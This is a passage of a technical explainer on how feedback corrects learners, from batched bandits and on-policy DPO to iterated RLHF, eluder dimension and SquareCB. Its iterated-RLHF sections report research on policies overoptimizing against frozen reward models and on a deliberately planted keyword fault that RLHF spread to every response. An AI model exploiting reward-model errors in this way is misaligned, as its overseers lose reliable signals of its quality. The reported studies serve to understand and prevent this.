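The first update removes 99% of the worst-case regret, and three updates bring it within a factor of 1.6 of the limit. These figures describe how the guarantee scales and omit constants and logarithmic factors, which would also affect a real learner's losses.

Each extra batch roughly halves the distance between the exponent and 1/2. The excess becomes a small constant factor once $2^M$ is about $\ln T$. The learner therefore needs about $\log_2 \ln T$ batches, or about four for a million rounds. Squaring the number of rounds, from a million to a trillion, adds one more batch.

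The schedule matters as much as the number of batches. Suppose a learner has two options with a gap of 0.5 and divides a million rounds into five equal batches. It tests both options for 200,000 rounds before its first update and has lost 50,000 units by then. On the best five-batch schedule, the first update comes after about 1,250 rounds, when the learner has lost about 310 units.

Perchet and colleagues, who were considering clinical trials, estimate that a study with their batch sizes would take a year and a half if each treatment's results took six months to arrive. UCB2, a refinement of UCB1 by Auer and colleagues, could use as many as 56 batches, which would take 28 years. UCB2 usually had lower regret in their simulations, but with normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, their five-batch schedule did better than UCB2 with about 50 batches.

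Gao, Han and colleagues prove that letting a learner decide when to end each batch as the results arrive can reduce the worst-case regret by at most a factor proportional to $M^2$, which is small when $M$ is small. They leave open whether any such improvement is possible. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for problems in which similar options have similar rewards.

### Why easy problems need more updates

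On easy problems, a learner can meet the worst-case standard and still lose far more than necessary. With two options and a gap of $\Delta = 0.5$, a learner that updates after every round loses about $\ln T/\Delta$, or 28 units in a million rounds, again leaving out constants. The four-batch learner has lost 400 by the end of its first batch, which is well below its worst-case guarantee of 1,600 but about fourteen times what the other learner loses in all million rounds.

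To do nearly as well as a fully sequential learner regardless of the gaps between the options, the learner has to update soon after it has enough evidence to drop one. It can do this by making each batch $q$ times as long as the one before. If the decisive evidence arrives just after a batch starts, the learner continues until the batch ends, having made at most about $q$ times as many trials as it needed. Covering $T$ rounds with $M$ such batches requires $q = T^{1/M}$. For a million rounds, $q$ is 1,000 with two batches, 32 with four and 2 with twenty.

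The number of batches needed is therefore about $\log T$, and squaring the number of rounds doubles it. Gao, Han and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least about $\log T/\log\log T$ batches to match the sequential rate, so the number can't be much lower. Here, adapting the schedule to the results does help. Esfandiari and colleagues use an adaptive schedule to obtain a bound that adds up $1/\Delta(a)$ over the inferior options, where the earlier bound used the value for the option closest to the best for all of them. The new bound can be lower by a factor as large as the number of options.

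### What the small numbers take for granted

In these results, the learner tests every surviving option in every batch before the last, which is practical only if there are few options. If a learner has a million rounds and a million options, it can't try every option twice. A language model has far more than a million possible responses.

A similar problem arises when an option is good in some situations and bad in others. Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Batched Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, assume that rewards change smoothly with the situation. Their learner divides the situations into bins and runs successive elimination within each bin. About $\log\log T$ batches are still enough, but only if the learner splits the bins into smaller ones from batch to batch. If the bins stay the same, regret grows as a higher power of $T$.

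The learner must also remember how each option did. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can carry only $W$ bits of memory from one batch to the next. In the hardest problems it constructs, half of the $K$ options are good and half are bad. To keep its regret low, the learner must acquire on the order of $K$ bits about which are good, but $M$ batches can pass on at most about $MW$ bits. It therefore needs at least about $K/W$ batches, however long they are. If the learner has only enough memory for a few averages, the number of batches it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of options.

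Like UCB1, these methods need rewards that are stable and right on average, since extra batches can't correct a consistent bias. If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, Esfandiari and colleagues prove that regret can be at least proportional to $T/M$, because the learner can't respond to a change until the batch ends. With a million rounds and four batches, $T/M$ is 250,000, compared with 1,600 in the table. Matching the sequential rate with three options would take roughly 600 batches.

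Finally, frequent updates can't replace tests of the options that currently look worse, as the greedy learner's neglect of C showed. So you can tell little from the number of times a developer collects new labels unless you also know which responses received them.

### How new comparisons improve the next batch

A language model can't test every response, but it can sample from its current policy, which still gives some probability to responses other than the most likely one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much this sampling helps when the labels are fresh. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an oracle picks the better response in each pair, and the developer updates the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate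 reward model.

The analysis describes each prompt and response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and considers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The target $\pi^*$, with parameters $\theta^*$, is the policy that maximizes true reward minus a KL penalty. Coverage here depends on the features. It is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction, the features of the target's responses have at most $C$ times the variance of those of the current policy's responses. A high $C$ means that the current policy rarely writes responses that differ in the ways that matter, so its comparisons reveal little about the target.

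Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage of any policy whose parameters are within a distance $r$ of the target's. It equals 1 at the target and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. If the policy is within $r_k$ of the target before a batch of $n$ comparisons, then afterwards, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of features, it is within about

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

A large enough batch moves the policy closer to the target. The policy then covers the target better, so the same number of comparisons leaves a smaller error in the next round. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. This simplified formula shows the effect with $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and $n = 400$.

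| Batch | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

The four batches contain 1,600 comparisons. If all of them had come from the starting policy, the coverage would have stayed at 403 and the final distance would have been about 0.50. Reaching 0.053 with comparisons from that policy alone would have taken about 144,000 of them.

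The theorem gives the convergence rate. If the starting distance is at most $R$ and each batch has at least about $C(R)$ comparisons, then after $K$ batches the squared distance is, with high probability, at most about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{n},\ R^2\eta^{2K}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can be smaller if the batches are larger. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of batches until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the target, the loop needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ batches and a total of about $\max\{R^2/\varepsilon^2,\ C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)\}$ comparisons.

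Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learners that see only comparisons of responses from the starting policy. Whatever method these learners use, their worst-case error is at least proportional to $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$, so they need at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach error $\varepsilon$. With fresh batches, $C(R)$ is no longer multiplied by $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the number of comparisons still depends on $C(R)$. If the starting policy almost never writes the responses that matter, the first batch must be very large whether or not fresh batches follow.

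The proof needs no optimism or other deliberate exploration because these policies keep some probability on every response that the starting policy could write, whereas the greedy learner stopped trying C. The batches also have to be large enough for rare responses to appear in them. The target is easier to reach than the best response, since it is a compromise between high reward and staying close to the starting policy.

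The other assumptions are stronger. True preferences must follow the same formula InstructGPT's reward model used, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. The learner must be able to represent the target policy, and the target's responses must vary in every feature direction. Coverage must improve fairly regularly as the policy approaches the target. Finally, the oracle must be exact, because otherwise the policy converges to the oracle's preferences instead of the true ones.

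That last assumption matters because fixed reward models supplied the labels in the paper's experiments. In one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went through three rounds of on-policy DPO. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 32.0% to 39.8% after the first round, 43.2% after the second and 45.4% after the third. Three passes of off-policy DPO gave 41.3%. The result supports the claim that sampling from the current policy helps, but the loop received no new human judgements. Experiments that retrain the reward model between rounds are a closer test of fresh feedback.

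Kim and colleagues also propose a version that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and the other half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to make the comparisons informative about every feature. This version no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage, and it brings back something like the systematic testing in successive elimination. But the construction requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt, and they leave open whether one can avoid this.

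### Counting deployments

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, proposed counting how many different policies a learner uses to collect data, because deploying a new policy can be costly or risky in areas such as medicine and robotics, even when collecting more data with an existing one costs little. They call a learner deployment-efficient if this number is low. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, makes half a million to a million deployments when learning to control simulated robots.

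The paper's own method, BREMEN, learned four such tasks with 5 to 10 deployments, each collecting 100,000 or 200,000 steps of experience. Between deployments, it trains the policy inside an ensemble of learned models that predict how the robot will move. These models stay frozen while the policy trains, so they are fixed proxies for the real environment, and the policy can exploit their errors. BREMEN limits this by starting each round of training from an imitation of the last deployed policy and taking small steps away from it. The next deployment then collects real data on what the new policy does, and the models learn from that too. Under the same limits, existing methods for learning from fixed data often made hardly any progress when repeated after each deployment.

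The number of deployments can't always be this small. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines deployment complexity as the number of deployments a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. Each deployment can collect a lot of data, but the amount must be fixed in advance and grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without that limit, a learner could try everything at random in one impractically large deployment.

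Huang, Chen and colleagues prove that for tasks with $H$ steps, in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, a learner needs at least on the order of $dH$ deployments if each deployed policy is deterministic. Such a policy explores only a few of the roughly $dH$ independent directions at a time. Randomized policies can explore many at once, but the learner still needs about $H$ deployments, up to a logarithmic factor. Their algorithms nearly match both lower bounds.

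They argue that the number of deployments depends on $H$ because a learner can't study late steps until it knows how to reach them. Suppose a treatment has 60 stages with ten possible drugs at each, and patients drop out as soon as they get the wrong drug. If a million patients get random drugs, on average only one completes six stages. The next deployment can use the right drugs for those stages and explore about six more, so the whole treatment takes about ten deployments. With a hundred times as many patients, each deployment would explore only two more stages.

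This obstacle doesn't arise when $H$ is 1, as in a bandit problem or when a policy writes a single response and gets a score. It affects systems whose early actions determine which situations they meet later. Neither count includes the harm a deployed policy can do before its next update.

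## Retraining reward models on the outputs of the policy they trained

Developers can give a language model fresh feedback without asking people to judge every response it writes in training. From time to time, they refit the reward model using new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Researchers call this iterated RLHF, and one round has four steps.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
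2. Ask the judges which response in each pair is better.
3. Retrain the reward model, usually on the new comparisons together with the older ones.
4. Optimize the policy against the new reward model.

The reward model stays frozen during the fourth step, so within a round the policy can exploit its errors as in ordinary RLHF. But the judges see the responses that exploit those errors in the next round. In the three-option example, this is like giving the learner B's stored value of 0.9 throughout a batch, then collecting a hundred real yes-or-no answers on B before the next batch. B's estimate would fall to about 0.54, and the learner would drop B.

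Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were early users of the procedure, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the source of the HH-RLHF chats. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), they wanted to fix reward models' poor calibration on high-scoring responses, where the differences between scores didn't match how often people preferred one response to another. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a lack of training data on such responses, which are the ones an optimized policy produces.

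### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues were the first to systematically study overoptimization in iterated RLHF. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labelers, as in the single-round scaling experiments. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it, with a very small KL penalty. They ran four rounds of each variant, mostly with eight random seeds.

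In the best variant, the reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, and the policy restarted from its original starting point each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every variant after the fourth round.

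The biggest difference appeared far from the starting policy. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's average gold score fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted each round kept a positive score at these distances, even when the researchers trained the reward model on less data.

Average scores can hide errors at the top of the range, which matter most for optimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again at high KL divergences, fastest in the first round. Retraining therefore lets the policy move further before the proxy becomes unreliable, but the proxy still becomes unreliable if the policy moves far enough.

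PPO samples from the current policy in every round, including the first, so on-policy sampling can't explain the improvement between rounds. The amount of data might, because a fourth-round reward model trained on all the data used 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Two other variants help separate the effects because they always train on 1,000 comparisons, taken either from the latest round or from all rounds so far. Both did much better than the first round and avoided its collapse, so it matters which policy generated the responses. Using all 4,000 comparisons was better still, mainly at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

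The first round was also easy to improve on, because 1,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful proxy in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment. A company's reward model usually starts with far more data, so a new round of labels may improve it less.

Keeping the old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping the old comparisons. With the smaller proxies, averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights into a single model, worked about as well as using only the latest one. With the larger proxies, using either the average score or the lowest score came close to the best variant by the fourth round. Coste and colleagues also tested the pessimistic rule of taking the lowest score, but here each reward model was trained on a different policy's responses, which should make shared errors less likely.

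### Why a better reward model may not rescue the policy

Bai and colleagues also restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round. This throws away the previous round's optimization, so Wolf and colleagues tried two alternatives. One was to continue from the last round's policy. The other was to start from a mixture of weights,

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}},$$

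where $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$ are the policy's weights at the beginning and end of the previous round, and $\eta$ sets how much of that round's training to keep.

Policies that continued from the previous one overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted improved in every round with the same method of selecting comparisons. The mixture improved on average but never quite matched restarting, and runs that had overoptimized badly didn't recover. The mixture did much better with the larger reward models, probably in part because policies overoptimize less against them.

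In the three-option example, correcting the estimates is enough because the learner picks the option with the highest estimate. But a language model's policy is a separate set of weights, and PPO changes those weights using only responses the policy generates. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long optimization had left the policy's responses with too little variety.

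For example, suppose that half of the original policy's responses are good, but only one in 10,000 is good after overoptimization, and that PPO uses batches of 256 responses. About 97% of the overoptimized policy's batches would contain no good response. Even a perfect reward model would give every response in such a batch a low score, so training would have nothing good to reinforce. If training restarted from the original policy, each batch would contain about 128 good responses. The carried-over policy is much like the greedy learner that never returns to C, except that its estimates are now right.

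A developer who discovers overoptimization may therefore need an earlier copy of the policy as well as new labels. But restarting from that copy means repeating the optimization in every round, and the policy can improve only as much as one round of training allows. The rounds also aren't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to a very different policy, which violates a condition of the usual convergence proofs.

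### What new samples do without new labels

Tang and colleagues (2024), whose main result appeared in the opening section, compared on-policy with offline preference training, as did *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). Both sets of results favored sampling from the current policy. Neither study tested repeated retraining on fresh labels, as the sources of their labels show.

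| Method | Who wrote the new responses | What labeled them |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, on-policy training | The current policy | A preference model fitted once |
| Tang and colleagues, offline training on newly written responses | Policies that had finished on-policy training | The gold model |
| Song and colleagues, RLHF | The current policy | A reward model fitted once |
| Song and colleagues, HyPO | The current policy | Nothing |

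In Tang and colleagues' main comparison, the learned preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from its training data. To see what on-policy sampling contributed, the researchers saved all the responses and labels from an on-policy run and trained another policy on them in random order. On three of the four tasks, this worked hardly better than ordinary offline training. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm. The comparisons apparently help most when the responses are close to those the policy currently produces.

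The one test with gold labels on new responses had a similar result. Policies that had finished on-policy training generated new pairs of responses, the gold model labeled them, and a policy starting from the supervised model learned from them offline. This policy improved only slightly, although the responses in its training data were much better than its own. In iterated RLHF, the new labels instead train a reward model, which then scores the policy's own samples.

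Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason why sampling can help without any new labels. Suppose the starting policy generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and never generates $y_3$, and people like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of the two responses in each comparison, relative to the same ratio under the starting policy. A policy that generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that generates each 10% of the time and $y_3$ the other 80%. PPO avoids this because it computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and the penalty for generating $y_3$ is infinite.

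Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean squared error of the learned rewards on the starting policy's responses (for DPO, these are the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities). Compared with the policy that best balances true reward against the KL penalty, Song and colleagues show that the loss, leaving out constants, is at most

$$C_{\text{all}}\,\varepsilon \ \text{ for DPO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_K\,\varepsilon \ \text{ for RLHF with a fixed reward model.}$$

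$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest factor by which any policy could make any response more likely than it was under the starting policy. $C_K$ is the largest such factor among policies whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K = 2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the highest score the reward model can give and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. $C_K$ is never larger than $C_{\text{all}}$ and can be much smaller, though it can grow exponentially with $K$. On-policy sampling thus limits how much the policy can amplify the reward model's errors, but it doesn't reduce $\varepsilon$, which depends on the labels.

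HyPO does this by adding to ordinary DPO a KL penalty computed on unlabeled samples from the current policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, it raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate, but it requires a separate reward model.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, also use no new samples. Their method gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses have become more likely under the current policy, and limits extreme weights. This reweighting approximates on-policy data, but it can't add comparisons of responses that the old data don't contain.

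### Errors that survive several rounds

A limited search found no 2026 replication of Wolf and colleagues' study at larger scale and with human labels. Two papers from May 2026 include experiments with iterated RLHF, but language models supplied the labels in both. Both papers are about errors that retraining may correct slowly or even reinforce.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built a fault into a 7-billion-parameter policy. When a prompt contained "can you", a little under half of the policy's responses were good answers that mentioned "AI", whether or not this was relevant. The rest were mostly poor answers that didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best response to each prompt with the worst. Only the preferred response mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the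 rejected one did in 0.1%. With human judges, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

These labels were reasonable. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one without the keyword. But a comparison doesn't record the reason for a preference, so the reward model learned to favor the keyword as well as quality. PPO then raised the share of responses containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

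Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds of iterated RLHF. In each round after the first, the best policy from the previous round answered 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and they trained the reward model on all the pairs collected so far. Policy training started over each time. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, the policy's win rate was also rising more slowly.

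The correction took so long because the optimized policy mentioned AI in nearly every response. In most new pairs, both responses therefore contained the word, so comparing them gave no evidence about whether it was desirable. These pairs mainly diluted the misleading ones from the first round. If none of the new pairs were misleading, the misleading share would fall from 41% to about 14% by the fifth round. Comparing two good answers, one with the word and one without, would have been informative, but the policy rarely wrote a good answer without it. Replacing GPT-4.1 with people wouldn't have changed that. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a strong link between quality and an unwanted trait.

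Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. The policy's responses determine what the reward model learns next, but PPO treats the reward model as fixed. Suppose that the reward model gives a response a score of $r$, that its true value is $U$, and that the reward model learns by reducing its squared error. One training step on that response then changes its score by about

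$$-\eta\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla r$ measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. If the response is overrated, its score falls. An optimizer that took this into account would discount overrated responses before the retraining happened. Gauthier and colleagues add a correction of this kind to the policy's objective and call the method foresighted policy optimization.

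In a simulation with known true values, standard iterated training first approached the best action and then drifted away from it over 4,000 rounds, while the foresighted version reached it. The failure was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and larger reward models could improve the standard method substantially. A bandit learner has the same problem when it assumes a linear relationship and the true one is curved. The simulated reward model also learned from only 50 stored recent samples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison.

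Gauthier and colleagues also trained a policy with a billion parameters for 500 rounds, using a frozen language model as the judge. They tested it on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Another model preferred the foresighted policy's answers to the standard policy's in 63% of cases, excluding ties. But this version used the judge to help choose which responses to train on, so it had more ground truth than the standard method. A version without that help won 55% of comparisons, excluding 374 ties. The experiment didn't include a policy trained against a frozen reward model, so it can't show whether retraining made the results worse.

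## Correction when the options are too many to try

UCB1 begins by trying every option once. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, responses of 100 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but even if only three tokens were plausible at each step, about $5 \times 10^{47}$ responses would remain. Testing a billion responses every second since the Big Bang would have covered about $4 \times 10^{26}$. A learner therefore can't correct its estimates one response at a time. Each test has to provide information about responses it hasn't tried.

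To get that information, the learner has to assume that rewards follow some pattern. Suppose that ten numbers describe each response (its length, how many sources it cites, and so on) and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Without noise, the learner can work out the weights from ten suitably varied tests and then calculate the reward of every other response. The assumption restricts the learner to a class $F$ of possible reward functions, and how fast feedback corrects the learner depends more on this class than on the number of options.

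### Counting the possible surprises

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of options in which each one can still surprise a learner that has fitted the results of the earlier ones. An option can surprise the learner if some function in the class fits all the results so far but is far from the truth for that option.

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use a slightly simplified definition. Let $f^*$ be the true reward function and $\varepsilon$ the smallest error that counts as a surprise. Take the longest sequence of options $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for which the class contains functions $f_1, \dots, f_m$ such that, for every $i$,

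$$|f_i(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| > \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j<i} \big(f_i(x_j) - f^*(x_j)\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

Each $f_i$ nearly matches the truth on all the earlier options but misses by more than $\varepsilon$ on $x_i$. The eluder dimension is the length $m$ of the longest such sequence, allowing any error size of $\varepsilon$ or more.

A generalized version of UCB1 keeps every function that fits the results reasonably well and picks the option with the highest reward under any of them. If the true function is among those it keeps, the loss in a round is at most the width, meaning the range of rewards that the remaining functions allow for the chosen option. Let $D$ be the eluder dimension and $|F|$ the number of functions in the class. Leaving out constants, the width can exceed $w$ in at most about $D \ln|F| / w^2$ rounds. The logarithm appears because rewards are noisy,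 and with more functions the learner has to tolerate a worse fit to avoid discarding the true one. The $k$-th widest round therefore has a width of at most about $\sqrt{D \ln|F|/k}$, and adding these up over $T$ rounds gives

$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim \sqrt{D \,\ln|F|\; T}.$$

The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives a regret bound for generalized UCB in this way. The number of options doesn't appear explicitly in the bound, but the bound can still depend on it through $D$, as two extreme cases show.

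In the first, rewards are linear in $d$ features. Without noise, two linear functions that agree on earlier options can disagree on a new one only if its features aren't a linear combination of the earlier options' features, which can happen at most $d$ times. Allowing for small errors raises the dimension to about $d \log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights, and Li and colleagues report that this is exact up to a constant. There are infinitely many linear functions, but the logarithm of the number the learner needs to tell apart is also about $d$. The regret is therefore about $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. With ten features and a million rounds, that is about 10,000 units, or 0.01 per round, however many responses there are.

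In the other case, at most one of $K$ options yields 1 and the rest yield 0. As long as untried options remain, the next one might be the good one, so every option can surprise the learner and the dimension is $K$. The class has only $K+1$ functions, and the logarithm of that number is about 1,082 for $10^{470}$ responses, but this small logarithm doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. A better algorithm doesn't help either, because if the good option is in a random place, any learner needs about $K/2$ tests on average to find it.

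The eluder dimension can also be small when rewards are far from linear. Suppose a response has 100 yes/no features, and its reward depends only on whether the number of yeses in some unknown subset of them is even or odd. There are $2^{100}$ combinations of features, but Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is at most 100. Writing the same rewards as an increasing function of a weighted sum would take at least $2^{50} - 1$ features.

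### Hidden options in neural networks

Reward models are neural networks, and even very simple networks can have a very large eluder dimension. A ReLU unit, a common building block of these networks, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) proved in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that the eluder dimension of a single ReLU unit with $d$ inputs grows at least as fast as $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$.

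With ten inputs and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is a billion, ignoring constants. The regret bound then exceeds $T$ until $T$ reaches about a billion times $\ln|F|$. Until then the bound is useless, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and so no learner can lose more than $T$.

The dimension is so large because the class contains a version of the hidden-option problem. If the constant is negative enough, the unit outputs 0 for nearly all inputs and something positive only for inputs close to one direction. The number of directions with non-overlapping positive regions grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. A learner that has seen only zeros can't rule out a positive region around any direction it hasn't tried. Li and colleagues independently proved a similar result with the smaller exponent $d/2$.

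Dong and colleagues also show that every algorithm needs at least about $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-2}$ tests to find a nearly optimal option in this class. The difficulty therefore comes from the class itself, not just from a weakness of the eluder dimension or of optimism.

But optimism can also make an easy problem hard. In another of their examples, the true rewards are linear, but the learner's class consists of two-layer networks, which can represent both the true function and linear functions with a narrow bump added somewhere. The optimistic learner assumes a high bump in a place it hasn't tested, tests that place, finds nothing, and moves the imagined bump elsewhere. Each test refutes an optimistic belief, as Ortner recommends, but eliminates only a tiny share of the possible bumps, so the learner needs exponentially many tests. A learner that considered only linear functions would need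 about $d$.

Bumps can stay hidden because part of the ReLU function is flat. If the reward instead rises with the weighted sum at no less than some minimum rate, the dimension is again proportional to $d$, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on how much the slope varies.

Dong and colleagues propose a more modest goal: finding a local maximum, an option that no small change would improve much. Their algorithm, ViOlin, learns to predict the reward and how it changes near the options it has tried, then picks the option with the highest predicted reward. The number of tests it needs depends on the complexity of the class, not on the number of inputs, though the guarantee requires rewards without noise. Such a learner keeps improving while a better option is nearby, but it can miss a much better one elsewhere.

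### When no function in the class is right

All these bounds assume that the class contains the true reward function. When it doesn't, the class is misspecified, and some of the learner's errors can remain however much feedback it gets. For example, the learner from an earlier section assumes that clicks rise or fall in a straight line with advert size, but the true click rates might be 0.2 for small adverts, 0.6 for medium ones and 0.4 for large ones.

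| Size | True rate | Fitted line after equal tests | Fitted line after many more large adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Large | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

A sloping line is always highest at one end, so the learner never picks medium adverts. It picks large ones and loses 0.2 in every round. Optimism doesn't help, because every other line it might consider is also highest at one end. As results accumulate, the learner's prediction for large adverts becomes exactly right, so comparing predictions with results for the options it picks would eventually show no problem, and only tests of medium adverts would reveal the mistake.

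*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) shows that if some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true mean reward for every option and situation, misspecification adds at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$ to the regret of its algorithm, SquareCB. Because this limit is proportional to $T$, it doesn't shrink per round as feedback accumulates. In the advert example, no line comes closer than 0.15 to all three rates, so the limit is about 0.26 per round, ignoring constants.

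A larger class would solve this problem, since a quadratic curve can pass through any three points. But a larger class can contain many more surprises, as the two-layer networks did. Developers face the same trade-off with reward models. A small model may not be able to represent the true values, as in the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, while a very flexible one may need far more comparisons before its predictions for untested responses are reliable.

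### Exploring without confidence intervals

SquareCB avoids the eluder dimension because it doesn't keep track of every function that might be true. It needs only some method for predicting rewards, such as a neural network that it updates after each result. In each round, it finds the option with the highest predicted reward and picks every other option $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,[\hat r(\text{best}) - \hat r(a)]},$$

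where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the algorithm favors high predictions. The option with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. With the stored estimates from the three-option example and $\gamma = 100$, SquareCB would at first pick B 95.1% of the time, A 3.0% and C 1.9%. It would therefore try C about once in 53 rounds, which is enough to correct C's estimate.

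Foster and Rakhlin prove that, whatever the predictions and the true rewards are, the expected loss in a round is at most

$$\frac{2K}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{4}\,\text{E}\big[(\hat r(a) - r(a))^2\big],$$

where $a$ is the option that the algorithm picks. A large expected loss is possible only if the predictions are also wrong about options that the algorithm is likely to pick, and the prediction method can learn from those errors. For a finite class, good prediction methods keep the total squared error to about $\ln|F|$, and the best choice of $\gamma$ then gives a regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln|F|}$.

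This bound holds for any finite class that contains the truth, whatever its eluder dimension. But it grows with the square root of the number of options, which for $10^{470}$ responses is $10^{235}$. SquareCB is useful when there are few options and rewards depend on the situation in complicated ways, such as when a website chooses among ten adverts for millions of visitors. Foster and Rakhlin also give a version for options that are points in a $d$-dimensional ball, where $d$ replaces the number of options, $K$, in the bound.

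They also show that logarithmic regret like UCB1's isn't generally possible with rich classes. For any number of rounds $T$, they construct problems with two options, a gap of at least 0.25 in every situation, and a class $F$ of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ functions. Every algorithm loses at least $\sqrt{T}/16$ on some such problem, even without noise. Over a trillion rounds, that is 62,500 units, while a bound like UCB1's, with $\ln|F|$ in place of $\ln T$, would be about 110.

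The decision-estimation coefficient extends the reasoning behind SquareCB to other classes. For a bandit problem, with $\hat r$ as the current predictions, it is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{f \in F}\ \text{E}_{a \sim p}\Big[\max_{a'} f(a') - f(a) - \gamma\big(f(a) - \hat r(a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The learner chooses the probabilities $p$ to keep its loss small, but accepts a loss that comes with a prediction error large enough to be informative. The maximum is taken over all functions that could be true, so it reflects the worst case. Li and colleagues report that Foster and others proved this coefficient necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples.

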